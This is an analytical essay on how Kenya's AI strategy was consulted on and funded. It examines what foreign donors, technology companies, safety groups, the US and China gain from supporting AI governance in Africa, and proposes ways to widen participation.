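Kenya's AI strategy went through an unusually broad consultation. The ICT ministry ran it with the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network of organisations that promote the use of data. Macdonald says it included government bodies, companies, academics, civil society, international partners and the wider public. She considers it a significant break with Kenya's older habit of top-down policymaking.

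The table lists how the drafters gathered views. Its last column is an inference from the format of each exercise and from Kenyan figures on internet use, not a record of who stayed away.

| How the drafters gathered views | Whom they could reach | Whom they would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews, workshops and focus groups | People whom the organisers already knew or could find | People who belong to no organisation |
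| Online survey | The 48% of Kenyans who use the internet | The other 52%, nearly 30 million people |
| Town halls at innovation hubs in the counties | People outside Nairobi who live near a hub | Villagers who live far from one |
| Public comment on the final draft | People able to read a long policy document | Many speakers of Kenya's 60 or more languages |

The town halls matter most here, because about 70% of Kenyans live in rural areas and the other methods favour people with an office or an internet connection. However, an innovation hub mostly attracts people who already like technology, and a meeting at a clinic or a cattle market would have drawn a different crowd.

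The consultation's effect on the strategy is harder to establish. Macdonald describes how the drafters collected opinions but identifies no passage that they added, dropped or rewrote as a result. Her study relies on published documents and includes no interviews, so there may have been changes she could not see. The drafters released a version for public comment, dated 14 January 2025, and the government launched the final strategy on 27 March. Someone could compare the two texts line by line and ask the drafters about each difference, but this would miss the influence of people the drafters had heard before January.

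In April 2026, South Africa's government released a draft AI policy and soon withdrew it because it contained citations that an AI program had fabricated. Cai and Guan call the episode cautionary. It also shows that publishing a draft lets people spot mistakes while the government can still correct them.

According to the University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation*, speakers at a webinar on African participation in AI warned of "participation-washing", or holding a consultation mainly to make a decision look fair. The Kenyan record neither supports nor refutes that accusation. In October 2026, *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI's Impact on Democracy in Africa* (Whitehead, 2026) announced an advisory council that will examine how AI policies affect public participation, before Kenya's 2027 election. Its members could usefully start by asking ministries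 to share the comments they received and explain what they did with them.

### What foreign donors gain

Donors can have several motives. An aid ministry may want Kenyans to have safer technology, and also want a finished project to show its own taxpayers, goodwill from a useful ally, and rules that its companies already know how to follow. These motives don't make the help worthless, but they can influence which countries and subjects get it.

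Macdonald reports that five outside organisations supported Kenya's AI strategy: the data partnership, the German development ministry, the European Union, Canada's IDRC and the British foreign ministry. GIZ ran the centre that delivered the German and European help. Macdonald writes that in the decades after independence, Kenya relied heavily on donors and consultants with interests in the outcome, and that policies written without local knowledge were more likely to fail. For the AI strategy, though, she documents outside support but no demands. Rwanda and Ghana wrote quite different policies with some of the same foreign advisers, so those who pay for the drafting don't necessarily decide the content.

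There is firmer evidence of influence over how closely AI systems are checked. When Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation assessed thirteen systems in Africa and Asia-Pacific with GIZ, it adapted its method to suit GIZ's programme and did lighter checks than in its full audit. This is the auditors' own account, but the difference in method is not disputed. GIZ published the method for others to use.

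Money also affects what the public learns. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned an audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. The audit, published in 2021, described gaps in the protection of patients' data. The same auditors examined a Latin American job-matching system with more than 25,000 registered job seekers, but nobody released that report, so the job seekers cannot learn whether the system treated them fairly. Secrecy is poor evidence of a donor's motives, though, because a report may stay secret after a ministry objects, a contract forbids publication or an official forgets about it.

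### What AI companies gain

AI companies can gain customers, skilled recruits and friendly relations with ministers. Microsoft runs AI projects in farming and health care in Kenya, IBM works there on digital identification, and Google has paid for digital training for thousands of people. Macdonald thinks these companies are critical to the country's AI development. She also describes close personal links between them and the government. Joseph Mucheru, the minister who appointed Kenya's taskforce on AI and blockchain, had led Google's business in sub-Saharan Africa. President William Ruto and his technology envoy, Philip Thigo, have met executives of Apple, Google, Intel and Microsoft in Silicon Valley.

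These links prove that the companies have access to the government, but not that any company got a rule changed. Macdonald reports no such case, though her method would rarely detect one, because a company that wanted to weaken a data law would probably ask in private. The same caution applies to talks in July 2026 between Kenya, the US embassy and the American Chamber of Commerce. Whitehead's *Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation* (2026) says the talks covered aligning the rules on data, which may mean anything from removing an unnecessary form to dropping a protection for Kenyan citizens.

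Company-run training for officials deserves closer attention, because the Pakistani trial of AI workshops found that the syllabus affected how much money officials directed to digitisation. In June 2026 Ruto said that Kenya was in talks with OpenAI about opening eastern Africa's first OpenAI Academy in Nairobi, as Whitehead reported in *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy* (2026). The trial gives some reason to expect that officials who took such courses would buy more AI, though they might also use it better. If Kenya accepts the academy, it could reduce the risk of unwise purchases by having someone with nothing to sell teach officials how to refuse a bad contract.

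### What safety groups, the United States and China gain

AI safety organisations gain contacts and recruits, and can more justifiably say that their concerns are worldwide. They may also hope that a minister who has taken their course will support their view of frontier risk at the UN. There is only weak evidence that they have influence, or that they lack it, though Nigeria's and Argentina's speeches at the UN in September 2026 certainly did not repeat a safety group's talking points. Some of these groups also provide a meeting place for people who no longer have one. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* counts AI Safety Connect among the side events that now bring together voices missing from the summits' main agenda.

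The United States gains when foreign governments buy American systems and write rules that suit American suppliers. China also gains customers, members for its new AI organisation, and support for its view of how the world should govern AI. A country that buys from either could find it hard to switch later. Cai and Guan warn that technology companies and aid agencies may bring in data standards and contracts that tie a country to one supplier, and compare this to development loans with conditions attached.

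Cai and Guan's best example is Cambodia, where Chinese and Japanese firms supply most of the AI market. They argue that a government has little room to enforce its own rules when suppliers determine how data flows and which standards apply. The example is more believable because scholars at a Chinese state university have no obvious reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of relying on Chinese firms. However, they do not describe a particular rule that Cambodia gave up. Their advice to include terms that prevent lock-in when making agreements with foreign partners would apply to Chinese suppliers as much as to American ones.

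### Why starting with willing ministries may be right

A funder can answer the complaint about hubs by pointing to its limited budget. With a hypothetical $1 million, it could give twenty countries $50,000 each or two countries $500,000 each. The biosafety programme spent about $380,000 per country and still left most of them with a draft and no working system. Grants of $50,000 would probably produce workshops and little else. Funders also have reason to choose governments that want the help. Macdonald credits Kenya's progress largely to political will at the top, which a foreign adviser cannot supply.

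A hub in one country may then serve its neighbours. Kenya and France are backing AI clusters in six countries, with €1.9 million for African language models, according to *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries* (Whitehead, 2026). The peacekeeping centre in Ghana trains officials from fifteen states. Both arrangements are more practical than opening an office in every capital.

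This defence justifies working in a few countries, but not every funder choosing the same few. If five organisations already pay for advice in Nairobi, a sixth might add little, while the same money could pay for the first AI specialist in Guinea-Bissau's government. That specialist might find no minister willing to listen, so the funder should look for one first, and may find one if it is prepared to write in Portuguese.

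The smallest states may be able to afford a specialist only by sharing one. Okolo and Raji name fourteen Pacific countries that could cooperate on AI governance. If they shared a specialist who cost $140,000 a year (another invented figure), each would pay $10,000. Each government would get only three or four weeks of the specialist's time, but that might be enough to read its one important AI contract of the year.

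Outside money can also protect people from their own government, since few ministries pay groups to criticise them. IDRC helps fund laboratories in public universities in Africa, and the heads of three of them, including Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso, won seats on the UN panel. They may have been strong candidates without that funding. Still, unlike a consultant's month-long visit, a university laboratory gives a scientist a reason to stay in the country and a position from which to disagree with a minister.

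### Travel money, translation and control of the agenda

The simplest remedy is to pay for people to attend. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is linked to Germany's Green party, set up a fellowship for civil-society experts from the Global South to attend the first UN dialogue. It covered international travel, local transport, up to three nights in Geneva and help with registration, according to CADE's *Heinrich Böll Foundation launches fellowship for Global South voices in AI governance* (2026). This removes an obstacle, since Nalwoga lists lack of money for regular attendance among Africa's difficulties. But the fellowship does not pay for the weeks of reading beforehand or the follow-up at home. The foundation intends to connect the first meeting with the second in New York, which could help if it sends some of the same people.

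Experience at the AI summits suggests that access alone has limited effect. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* notes that the summits have typically been invitation-only. India created more ways for researchers and campaigners from poorer countries to take part, but Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* concludes that people outside government and business still had little power over agendas and outcomes. A funder would therefore learn more by recording which proposals its fellows made and whether any government adopted one than by counting the plane tickets it bought.

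Translation could reach more people, but the task is enormous. Africa has over 2,000 languages. Chair said that Masakhane works on 50 of them, and the British-funded language project covers more than 40. Most of this work helps people use AI, which is valuable, but a farmer who can question a chatbot in her own language still has no say in the AI strategy. For a consultation, discussing three concrete questions on local radio and taking answers by phone may be cheaper than translating a hundred pages. One question could be whether a computer should be allowed to stop a pension before anyone has called, which people can answer without knowing how a model works.

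Another approach is to let people in poorer countries choose the subject. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in New Delhi, brings together research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It planned five projects for its first year, including tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women and guidelines for public purchasing. These priorities differ from those of the government testing network. Urvashi Aneja, whose organisation Digital Futures Lab helped found the Global South network, argued that many countries will not soon have their own safety institute, and that independent groups can notice problems that laboratory tests miss.

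Local control has weaknesses too. The founding partners include two groups from India and one from Rio de Janeiro, so a network run from the global South could still overlook Laos or Malawi. Industry partners, including Microsoft, promised infrastructure and data, which may make it awkward for the network to criticise them. Another founding partner, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, pointed out that several similar networks were starting at the same time and asked them to coordinate. Without coordination, small organisations could use their limited staff time attending one another's launch events.

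Some evidence suggests that control of a meeting's agenda changes what the meeting produces. When India hosted the summit in New Delhi, it secured voluntary commitments from major AI companies to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. The second commitment addressed an earlier complaint by Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission that most tests were in English. No African country had hosted a summit in that series, and the limited African support for the New Delhi declaration suggests that India could not simply speak for Africa.

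Each funder could, at very little cost, publish a list of its grants by country and amount, with the name of the person who chose the subject. Journalists could then see whether a company had paid for the officials' course shortly before winning a contract, and other funders could see that nobody was working in Mozambique. Publication would replace some of the present suspicion with facts that people can check, though it would not change donors' interests or reveal secret payments.

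The UN panel's open call has the best record so far of bringing more nationalities into a forum. It combined public applications with attention to geography and gave African states eight of forty seats, while the testing network has one African member in ten. The two bodies do different work, and a government cannot join a testing network without people who can test models. Organisers of training courses and fellowships could still easily copy the method. They could advertise in French and Portuguese as well as English, reserve some places for county officials and for people from countries that have never taken part, and publish the number of applications from each group. If nobody from the Pacific applied, they would know the problem began before selection.
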